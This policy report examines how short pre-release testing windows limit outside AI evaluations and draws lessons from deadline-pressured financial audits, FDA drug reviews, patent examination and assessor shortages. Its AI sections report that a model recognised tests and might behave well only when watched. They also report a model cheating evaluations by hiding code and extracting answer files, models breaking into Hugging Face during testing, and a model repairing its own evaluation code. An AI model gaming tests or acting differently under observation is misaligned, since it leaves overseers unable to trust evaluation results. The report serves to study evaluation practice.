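| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
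| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days, from access to final report | SecureBio |

Some of these figures count days of access and others count days of work. OpenAI said METR's evaluation of two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, lasted 15 days, while METR said it lasted three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI meant working days. METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's access began four weeks before the release, though the evaluation took three weeks.

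The table shows no steady decline in the length of testing windows. Both three-day windows are from 2026, which agrees with what testers told Axios, but SecureBio's 18-day window is from 2026 too. The assessors also had different jobs. SecureBio could reuse biology benchmarks it had run on earlier models, while Apollo was looking for deception by a model that often suspected it was being tested.

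The sample is also unrepresentative, because many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. This could bias the sample in either direction. Developers may not want to disclose an embarrassingly short window, which would make the published windows longer than is typical. But evaluators have a reason to mention a short window when they explain the limits of their results, which would have the opposite effect.

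A list of testing windows also leaves out assessors who got no access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models.

### The outside tests of Claude Opus 4.6

The testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is a well-documented example of what evaluators can and can't conclude in a few days. The AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early snapshot of the model. The institute focused on whether the model would try to sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally.

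The institute found no sabotage, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 26% of the safety research tasks, compared with 60% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it was in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0%. But when the institute showed it a single conversation and asked, it identified the conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Opus 4.6 was better at recognizing tests and less likely to mention them, so not mentioning a test was poor evidence that it had failed to recognize one.

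The institute listed what its tests could have missed. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, wait until it was confident nobody would catch it, or respond to a trigger the tests did not contain. It might have behaved well because it recognised the simulation. The institute had also tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and not looked at other ways the model could be dangerous.

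Extra days would have helped with some of these gaps more than others. More runs would have made rare sabotage easier to catch, and more scenarios would have widened the search. A model that waits until nobody is watching is harder to detect, and another two weeks of similar tests might not have revealed it. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions about the early snapshot appeared to hold for the final model too, so the common worry that the two might differ mattered less here.

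Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Anthropic's model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, though miclchen noted that Apollo's testing window was shorter than the time between those dates. In preliminary testing, Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment. In a joint summary with Anthropic, it told readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

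The underlying problem was that the model recognised tests, and the short window made this decisive because designing tests it would not recognise takes time. A longer window would at least have let Apollo try to design them.

Apollo's refusal was probably the best outcome available to readers. If it had published a short report with no bad findings, many readers would have been reassured. Even so, the system card has a heading called "External testing from Apollo Research", and anyone who reads only the contents page could assume that Apollo had checked and approved the model. The developer lost little, since no law made the release depend on Apollo's report. An assessor whose client needs a certificate by a fixed date would find it much harder to decline.

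In a one-week window, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether the model could give biology experts accurate laboratory instructions and useful ideas in a national security context. Anthropic's system card describes the question but gives no result, so the public can't tell what the testing found.

Anthropic's own staff, also under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It did not think the risk was significant for this model, partly because it had found no dangerous hidden goals. This reasoning is a little circular, since some of the evidence came from evaluations the model had helped to repair. An outside evaluator with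 three days to test a model would be tempted to use it in the same way.

### What more time would leave unsolved

Lack of time is only one limit on an evaluation, and for some models it may not be the most serious. METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model kept cheating by exploiting faults in the tests. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden checks, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

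The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. With more time, METR could have repaired some of the faulty tasks and tried other instructions, which it believes can affect how often a model cheats. Running the same tasks for another month without these changes would have produced more cheating.

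Old tests also stop being useful as models improve. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving close to 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic wrote that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. An evaluator would learn little from a test like that, even with more time to run it.

Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious, unpublished security flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, ten tasks would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model on them. Larger tests also use more computing power, which a longer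 testing window does not pay for.

The kind of access matters as well. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it. The lowest is black-box access with minimal background information. The middle adds substantial information and a partial view inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The highest gives full access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information about its training and safeguards.

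Deeper access can partly make up for a short window. An evaluator who sees the model's probabilities can get a more precise estimate from fewer runs than one who has to count outcomes. But Charnock and colleagues warn that time and access can't fully replace each other. An evaluator with three days has little use for hundreds of pages about the training data. And some faults, such as a hidden trigger planted during training, are very hard to find from outputs alone, however long the evaluator looks. During a long window, the developer may also keep changing the model, so the version the evaluator received in the first week may differ too much from the one the public gets.

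Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from testing being voluntary, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers. If he is right, developers could still restrict access in other ways under a rule that only lengthened the window, such as by lowering usage limits.

Some evaluators think testing just before release starts too late, however long it lasts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their safety. A longer testing window before public release would not have prevented the break-in.

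## What deadline pressure did to financial audits and other inspections

Most of the evidence on short AI testing windows comes from evaluators describing their own work. Older kinds of inspection have left better records, because auditors, drug reviewers and patent examiners handle thousands of similar cases, some in a hurry and some not. The closest precedent for a new audit duty with a fixed starting date comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

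### The first internal-control audits

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company to report every year on whether its internal controls work, and its auditor to give an opinion on them. Internal controls are the routines that prevent or catch errors in a company's accounts, such as having a second person approve every large payment. Larger companies had to comply for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004, and small companies had later deadlines.

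Companies and auditors were both short of time. The law had required American companies to maintain internal controls since 1977, but many had neglected them. In 2004 these companies were repairing their controls, and often writing them down for the first time. Many finished their own assessments later than planned, which left auditors less time and often forced the auditors to plan an audit before the company had stable controls to examine.

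The auditors were also working under a new standard, Auditing Standard No. 2, written by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. PCAOB staff were still publishing answers to questions about it in January 2005, after the fiscal year had ended for companies with a December year-end.

Inspectors from the regulator, the PCAOB, then examined parts of a limited selection of these audits. Its *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) concluded that first-year audits were often less effective and less efficient than the standard intended. The report blamed the limited time, a shortage of staff experienced in testing controls, and the resulting strain on resources.

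Much of the work was wasted. Inspectors found that in most of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had tested every area in much the same way, whatever its risk. Some teams did more work than necessary on low-risk areas, while some high-risk areas got too little attention. Most teams also began with detailed tests of individual processes. Starting with company-wide controls, such as how managers monitor the other controls, might have shown them which detailed tests they could cut back. Most ran the controls audit and the ordinary audit of the accounts as two separate jobs, although one set of tests could have served both.

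Time pressure caused some of this waste. The regulator attributed the failure to combine the two audits largely to outside time limits. Auditors feared that they would not finish testing the controls until late in the year, and that bad results would then force them to do extra work on the accounts at the last minute. Some also did work themselves that the standard allowed them to take from others, because they worried that waiting for it would make them miss the deadline. A team that is already behind may feel it has no time to plan, even though good planning saves time later.

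Auditors also did some of the most important steps badly. In a walkthrough, an auditor follows one transaction, such as a sale, through the company's systems until it appears in the accounts. Many auditors instead used different transactions for different stages, and often switched at the points where an error was most likely. Some teams then failed to examine those points closely. Others didn't ask the company's staff enough probing questions to identify missing controls.

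Auditors had particular difficulty with problems that came to light late. When one control fails, another may make up for it. For example, a company that doesn't check every invoice might compare its total payments with its budget each month. The inspectors found that some auditors took management's word that such a compensating control worked, without testing it. Others accepted something as general as senior managers' oversight of the accounts. These auditors had found the original weakness, so they satisfied the first term of the quality formula. But without time to test the client's answer, they could easily report the weakness as less serious than it was, or leave it out.

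PCAOB's evidence has limits. Its inspectors concentrated on high-risk areas, and it described its findings with words such as "most" and "some" instead of counts. It had no earlier year of such audits for comparison. The short deadline also coincided with a new standard, inexperienced staff and neglected controls, so nobody can tell from these inspections how much harm the deadline did by itself. And because PCAOB had written the standard, it had some reason to blame first-year conditions for problems that the standard may have caused. It replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5 for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2007, three years after the first audits.

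### Busy seasons and shorter filing deadlines

To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers need to compare hurried and unhurried audits that are otherwise alike. They can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it in the client's accounts. One common sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are amounts a company records before or after the cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't yet paid for. They are abnormal when they are larger or smaller than a statistical model predicts for that company, which may mean that managers adjusted the profits and the auditor let them. But the company prepares the accounts, so accruals are at best a rough measure of the auditor's work.

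About two-thirds of US listed companies end their fiscal year on 31 December, so auditors have a busy season early in the following year. *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality* (López and Peters, 2012) examined whether audits in this season are worse. In 8,384 company-years from 2006 to 2009, busy-season clients had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or just beat certain profit targets.

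Companies with a December year-end may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with their auditors. Many retailers, for example, close their books after the Christmas sales. López and Peters therefore measured how much of each auditor's business came from clients with the same year-end. The link between a December year-end and lower quality was stronger where that share was larger. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because December companies have worse accounts, though auditors whose clients share a year-end may also differ from other auditors in other ways.

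Studying the same company before and after it changes its year-end is a better way to rule out differences between clients. *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* did this and found that companies moving to a quieter period paid lower fees and needed less audit effort, but that audit quality did not change. This is evidence against a large busy-season effect, but it isn't decisive, because a company usually has a reason for changing its year-end, such as a merger, that may also disturb its accounts.

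Auditors have had decades to get used to the busy season, and they hire and schedule for it. A newly shortened deadline is more like what AI assessors face. In the 2000s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, cut the time companies had to file their annual reports from 90 days after year-end to 75. Its *Revisions to Accelerated Filer Definition and Accelerated Deadlines for Filing Periodic Reports* then reduced the limit to 60 days for companies with at least $700 million of shares in outside hands, starting with fiscal years that ended on or after 15 December 2006. Smaller companies under the rule stayed at 75 days.

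Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, compared companies that the new deadlines affected differently. A company that already had its audit report within 75 days could carry on as before, while one that usually took 85 days had to hurry. Earnings quality fell only where the deadline shortened the time between year-end and the audit report. If some other event that year had damaged everyone's accounts, earnings quality should also have fallen at the companies that were already early.

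This comparison is more convincing than one between December companies and the rest, but companies that had always been slow may have had more complicated accounts or worse controls. The first cut also came at nearly the same time as the section 404 audits, which probably added more work for those companies than for others.

Doyle and Magilke (2013), in *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, checked the rule's effects in a different way, by measuring how much share prices moved when a company filed its report. An earlier report should move prices more because the news is fresher, and a less reliable report should move them less. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* counted misstatements that first entered the accounts just after each change. Together, the three studies show a clear difference by company size:

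| Deadline cut | Smaller companies under the rule | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 75 days | A sharper fall in earnings quality (Lambert and colleagues); more new misstatements (*Accelerated Filing Deadlines*); a weaker market reaction (Doyle and Magilke) | No similar rise in misstatements; no significant change in market reaction |
| 75 to 60 days | Did not apply | No similar rise in misstatements; a stronger market reaction |

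Larger companies seem to have coped, and the market reaction suggests that their investors even gained from the second cut. These companies had bigger finance departments, more practice and probably more influence over their auditors' schedules. One working paper, Alsabahi (2018), is more favourable to the shorter deadlines. It compared companies just on either side of the rule's cut-off (a regression discontinuity design), assuming that they were otherwise nearly identical. Companies with the shorter deadline did not generally make more mistakes, except for those that had newly become large filers. That exception and Lambert and colleagues' finding that the first cut hurt more than the second both fit the idea that the first encounter with a deadline does the most harm.

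Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said the time pressure was worst when they were receiving and evaluating complex valuations, such as those of derivatives, pensions and goodwill, and when they were settling the corrections the auditor wanted the client to make. Both tasks take place late in an audit and depend on other people, so an audit firm can't speed them up much by adding junior staff.

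Companies mostly met the shorter deadlines. Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2011), in *Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX Section 404 affect the timeliness...*, found no change in how often companies filed late, except among those that disclosed weaknesses in their controls, about half of which were late. Outsiders could therefore treat a late report as a hint of trouble, but they could not tell from a punctual one whether the auditor had hurried.

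*Unexpected Consequences* found that the SEC's new deadlines also slowed audits of small companies they did not cover, if a high proportion of the auditor's other clients were covered. Auditors had moved resources to the more urgent jobs. A small AI company could likewise wait longer for a routine assessment in a month when its assessor's largest clients all have reports due.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

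Drug reviews provide a more direct measure of missed problems, because dangerous drugs eventually harm patients. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fund faster reviews. In return, the agency has had to meet deadlines for nine in ten applications. The deadline for a standard drug was 12 months at first and later 10. For a priority drug, which treats an unmet need or clearly improves on existing drugs, it was six months. Missing too many deadlines could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

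In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. FDA economists objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said the agency's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005: 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others.

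These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about four of them would have had problems, so the finding rests on about nine extra drugs. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but with numbers this small, a dispute over how to classify four or five drugs matters a great deal.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They showed that deadlines changed the agency's behaviour. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and it fell sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak before the agency had deadlines.

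They then compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The odds that the maker would stop selling some form of the drug were 1.54 times as high, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

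Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may pile up at the deadline and cause more problems later even if nobody rushes. To account for this, Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of drugs already available for that disease, and the maker's previous approvals. They also matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. These methods can't correct for differences that reviewers noticed but the data don't record.

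Later studies have reached different conclusions. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs* (Brennan, 2017) reports on a separate study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, in which approval near a deadline was again associated with significantly more safety problems. But Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that, apart from priority status and an existing boxed warning, the easily measured facts of a drug's review generally don't predict its later problems. They suggested that reviewers may have been unable to foresee these problems with the data they had. The FDA economist who led the 2008 challenge co-wrote the paper, and the agency has an interest in its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be right for many drugs.

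Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a better way to separate haste from difficulty by studying informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, that are unrelated to how long a drug has been under review. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would come in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% in a group of other countries and the EU. In the US and EU data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times.

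Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and in the US the result held after they allowed for each drug's market size. Drug makers also didn't seem to be timing risky applications for the Christmas rush, because drugs *due* for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others. In years when a larger share of approvals came in December, the December drugs also had more reported adverse effects per drug. The main weakness is that doctors and patients report only some adverse effects. Even so, this is probably the strongest evidence that hurried reviewers miss things, and no rule required these reviewers to hurry.

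The likely mechanism is rushed work at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the drug's label. The label tells doctors the safe dose and who should not take the drug. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that deadlines left too little time for work on the label and for debate. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. A hurried reviewer may therefore be right to approve a drug but attach the wrong warnings to it.

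### Patent examiners and food inspectors

Patent examination shows what happens when the same person has less time for each case. Frakes and Wasserman have reported that a US patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion raises an examiner's pay but cuts the time allowed per application by about 10 to 15%, and the patent office expects its most senior examiners to take about half as long as its most junior ones.

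Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Because the study compares each examiner with their own earlier work, the result can't be explained by more lenient people holding senior posts. A promotion also changes other things, including how closely a supervisor checks the work. But examiners gain experience over time, which should improve their work, so losing time may do more harm than the results show.

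The law partly explains the direction of the errors. It treats an application as valid until the examiner finds a reason to reject it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. Many AI assessments work the same way. An assessor that has found no problem by the last day usually reports that it found none, so running out of time for tests favors the client.

Even an ordinary day's schedule can affect an inspection. In 2020, Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel reported in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* that food-safety inspectors cite fewer violations the longer they have already spent inspecting that day, and fewer when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. They cite more after visiting a place with poor compliance. An inspector's schedule should have little to do with how clean the next kitchen is, so much of the difference must come from the inspection.

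### What applies to AI assessments

Everyone notices a missed deadline immediately, while the harm from a weak review may take years to appear, if it appears at all. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that this difference was why the FDA put punctuality first. An AI assessor facing a launch date or a legal deadline has very similar incentives.

The drug, patent and food inspectors were also public officials whom their clients had not chosen. Their work still got worse under time pressure, so a rush can make inspectors less likely to find a problem even when they have no inclination to favor their clients. Paying AI assessors from public funds, or choosing them by lottery, would not by itself protect them from having too many assessments due at once.

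The Illinois audits due from 2028 are the closest match to section 404. They too will check a company's controls annually, under a new law that few people have applied before. If the precedent holds, the first round will be the weakest. Auditors will spend too much time on documents that are easy to check, such as training records, and too little on hard questions, such as whether a developer would delay a model that failed its safety tests. They will also take management's word for some late repairs. A larger budget alone would not prevent this, since auditors in 2004 wasted effort and missed important areas at the same time.

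AI audits probably won't improve as quickly as financial audits. A financial auditor returns each year to a company whose payroll and sales systems work much as they did before, and applies accounting rules that change slowly. A frontier developer may replace its main models several times between audits and also rewrite its safety framework. What an auditor learns about how the company makes decisions should stay useful, but its knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses may be out of date before the next audit starts.

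Pre-release evaluations have more in common with drug approval, because both concern one product shortly before it reaches the public. But a drug reviewer starts with the results of years of trials and has months to study them. An AI evaluator often has to produce the evidence within the testing window, so a shorter window leaves less evidence and less time to study it. However, an AI evaluator can decline to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, an option that the FDA's deadlines discouraged.

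The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI evaluation. The SEC's first cut took 15 days out of 90, or about 17%, and auditors could do some of their work before the year ended. Going from a three-week AI evaluation to a three-day one is a cut of 86%, and evaluators can do little in advance except prepare the tests. The good results for large companies show only that well-prepared organisations can absorb a modest cut.

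These studies will also be hard to repeat for AI. The drug researchers in Brennan's report had a median of 11.7 years of safety records for each product, and few AI models stay in use for nearly that long. An experiment would be quicker. A developer could give the same model to two equally skilled teams, one for three days and the other for four weeks, and compare the problems they find.

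## Inexperienced assessors who enter during a rush

The drug reviewers and patent examiners who made more mistakes when hurried were trained for the job, but a spike in demand also brings in people who aren't. In 2004 this happened inside established audit firms, which were short of staff who had tested internal controls before, whereas in AI assessment entire firms may be new.

Starting an assessment firm is easiest just before a deadline. Established assessors are full, so fees are high and clients will consider a firm they have never heard of. A new firm needs little equipment, and the client may only want a document by a certain date. Even careful clients have trouble judging skill. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". He adds that an impressive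 LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether someone has ever done it. Bad work may also have few consequences for the new firm, because a client that has its certificate has no reason to look for mistakes in it.

How many newcomers enter depends on the entry rules. Under open entry, anyone can offer assessments, and clients have to judge an assessor's competence themselves. Gated entry requires an official body to approve a firm first. For example, auditors of US listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

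### Open entry: data protection officers

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and gave organisations until 25 May 2018 to comply. Many had to appoint a data protection officer, who trains staff, checks that the organisation follows the law and deals with the regulator. Public authorities need one, and so do companies whose main business involves monitoring people, or processing sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. The law requires officers to have "expert knowledge" of data protection, but they don't have to pass an exam or hold a licence.

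The IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, first estimated that organisations would need at least 28,000 officers. A note on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, predicted strong competition for them because privacy professionals were already scarce. *Study*, by Pfeifle and Heimes, then put the association's worldwide estimate at 75,000. They counted large companies in each industry, assumed what share would need an officer, and used trade with the EU to extend the American figure to other countries. To be conservative, they left out all small and medium-sized companies.

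The estimate was far too low. Fennessy (2019), in *Study*, calculated from registrations in 12 countries that some 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer about a year after the law took effect. That figure isn't directly comparable with the estimate, because one officer can serve several organisations. In France, just under 18,000 people served almost 52,000 organisations. Germany, with close to 200,000 of the 500,000 organisations, had also required officers before the GDPR. If the French ratio held for the other 300,000, they needed about 104,000 officers, while the association's method had implied about 23,500 for the whole EU.

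Many of these people probably already worked for the organisations that appointed them. In a survey before the deadline, four in ten companies planned to give the job to their existing head of privacy. Half planned to choose someone from that person's team or train another employee. Fewer than one in ten expected to hire from outside or use a law firm or consultancy. The respondents were members of the association or readers of its newsletter, so their companies were more likely than most to have privacy staff to promote. Companies without privacy staff had to train a beginner or share an officer with others, and sharing was clearly common in France.

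Because entry was open, enough new officers joined within about three years of the law's adoption to meet a demand several times larger than expected. The registrations don't show how many of them were experts, because regulators recorded the appointments without testing the appointees.

The comparison with AI assessment is also loose, because most of this work was advice. An organisation that follows bad advice may be fined, so it has some reason to choose its adviser carefully. A company that hires a careless assessor may get the clean report it wanted. If open entry brings in weak firms, clients are therefore less likely to avoid them when hiring assessors than when hiring advisers.

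### Gated entry: the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme

The US Department of Defense chose gated entry for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to protect it to a federal standard since 2017, but for years the government mostly took their word that they did. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the department's inspector general checked ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. Under CMMC, many contractors would need an outside firm to check 110 security requirements every three years.

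An assessment firm must meet 12 conditions before the Cyber AB, the scheme's accreditation body, authorises it. They include a background check, a review of foreign ownership, insurance, and a certified assessor and quality lead. The firm must also pass a government assessment of its own security. Anyone who leads an assessment needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress.

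The Cyber AB did not always apply these conditions properly. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed 11 authorised firms. The Cyber AB had authorised four of them without verifying that their quality leads held the right certificate. It had not adequately verified that any of the 11 had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead on its team. The firms may have been competent, but clients who trusted the authorisation were relying on incomplete checks. The inspector general blamed the department, which had no process for checking the Cyber AB's work.

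A firm can also be authorised before it has much practice. CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to contractors, counted 431 certificates awarded when there were 83 authorised firms, or about five per firm. Many assessors were new too. GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and Secureframe (2026), a compliance software company, cites 759 for March. If none left in between, about one in six assessors in March had been certified for roughly three months or less.

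### Whether the gate caused a queue

Reports of long waits are common, but almost everyone who has published figures sells something to contractors. CyberSheath reported that assessment firms were booking six to nine months ahead. KLC Consulting, an assessment firm, said in *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* that it was taking bookings well into 2027. Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) cited experts who wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100 authorised firms, to shorten waits and lower fees. One estimated that only about 1% of the 100,000 contractors that needed a certificate had one.

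Yet many assessors seem to have had time to spare. Contractors received only about 178 new certificates in March 2026. Secureframe calculated that the 759 assessors could have done 1,518 assessments that month if each had done two alone, though it called this a generous upper limit. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) assumes, more realistically, that a team of two completes two assessments a month and that a separate assessor can check the quality of four. Every two assessments would then need 2.5 assessors, so 759 assessors could do about 607 a month, more than three times the number of certificates issued in March.

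Assessors can be idle even when many assessments are booked. Contractors may book dates far ahead because they aren't ready yet, or they may all want the same few well-known firms while newer ones wait for work.

The assessors' spare time in March would not have lasted. KLC Consulting estimated that 77,000 contractors needed certification. Renewing that many certificates every three years takes about 2,140 assessments a month, which is three and a half times what the assessors could do under Summit 7's assumptions. Spreading out the requests probably would not have been enough, although KLC argued that it would. The department planned to phase the requirement in until November 2028, so the shortage would have grown gradually, and the number of assessors was rising quickly. But clients who weren't ready in March could not use the free capacity, and many would have wanted assessments at the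 same time later.

GAO had warned of this in March 2026. The department had not assessed or documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors, and officials said they could waive the requirement where necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers could defeat the scheme's purpose of verifying that companies protected their data.

On 13 July the Department of War suspended the outside-certification phase, which would have started on 10 November, along with the later phases. The main reason was the cost to small businesses, according to CSIS and the official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said there weren't enough assessors to do the evaluations in time, according to *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

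More assessors would have lowered that cost only slightly. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessment firm. The Small Business Administration estimated that the total could reach about $594,000 with repairs to the company's security included. Eliminating the firm's fee would have cut that total by only about 5%.

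SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported in September that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since the responses came from contractors affected by the scheme. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes by late October.

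Restricting who could become a CMMC assessor avoided some of the quality problem but made contractors wait for assessments. The department could not quickly admit hundreds of firms without making entry easier, so the shortage of assessors threatened the November date. The department then removed the requirement, and contractors went back to assessing themselves, with government checks on a selected few, even though CMMC was created because self-assessment had worked badly. A strict entry rule can therefore lead to less outside assessment than a lax one if delay and cost make the scheme unpopular. The EU's rules for notified bodies could also be dropped before August 2028, though manufacturers there are already used to outside assessment of many products.

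### Newcomers to AI assessment

Outside the EU's product rules, AI assessment is mostly open to new entrants. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Third-party assessors were a fairly small part of that market. The department expected them to serve companies that lack the skills to assess AI themselves, and such companies would also find it hard to tell a good assessor from a bad one.

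The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. That would mean growth of about 30% a year. If staff numbers grew as fast and nobody left, about two in five people in the field would have less than two years' experience at any time. Automation will probably let each assessor do more, which would lower that share, while staff turnover would raise it. A deadline would lead firms to hire many of the newcomers in the same few months.

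New assessors will have few settled methods to learn. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents about AI audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of a system interact with each other and their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, so a beginner would find few worked examples. The proposals included more than 28 different approaches, and the roles of the people involved often differed from what an independent audit would traditionally require. Davis and colleagues searched for documents in late 2024, so they missed two years of fast development, and commercial firms don't publish everything they do.

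Without a standard, the assessor's own judgement matters more. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always has to help the client define good performance. An experienced assessor can recognise when the client's definition leaves out the system's most likely failure, whereas a beginner may accept the definition and miss the problem despite running the tests competently.

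The lack of standards also makes it hard to restrict who can become an assessor. The Pentagon could train and examine assessors because every contractor at the same level had to meet the same 110 requirements. Chowdhury similarly says that there has to be something to assess people against if they want recognition as AI assessment experts. Brown would build accreditation first. Both run established firms and might gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but their descriptions of the problem are believable and not very flattering to their own profession.

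Accountants are unusual newcomers because they have plenty of experience in a neighbouring field. The joint AICPA and AIUC offering, which includes quarterly tests of AI agents, brings them into AI assessment alongside technical testers. Accountants know how to gather evidence, stay independent and take responsibility for a written opinion, while technical testers know how AI systems fail. Desai argues that a credible assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

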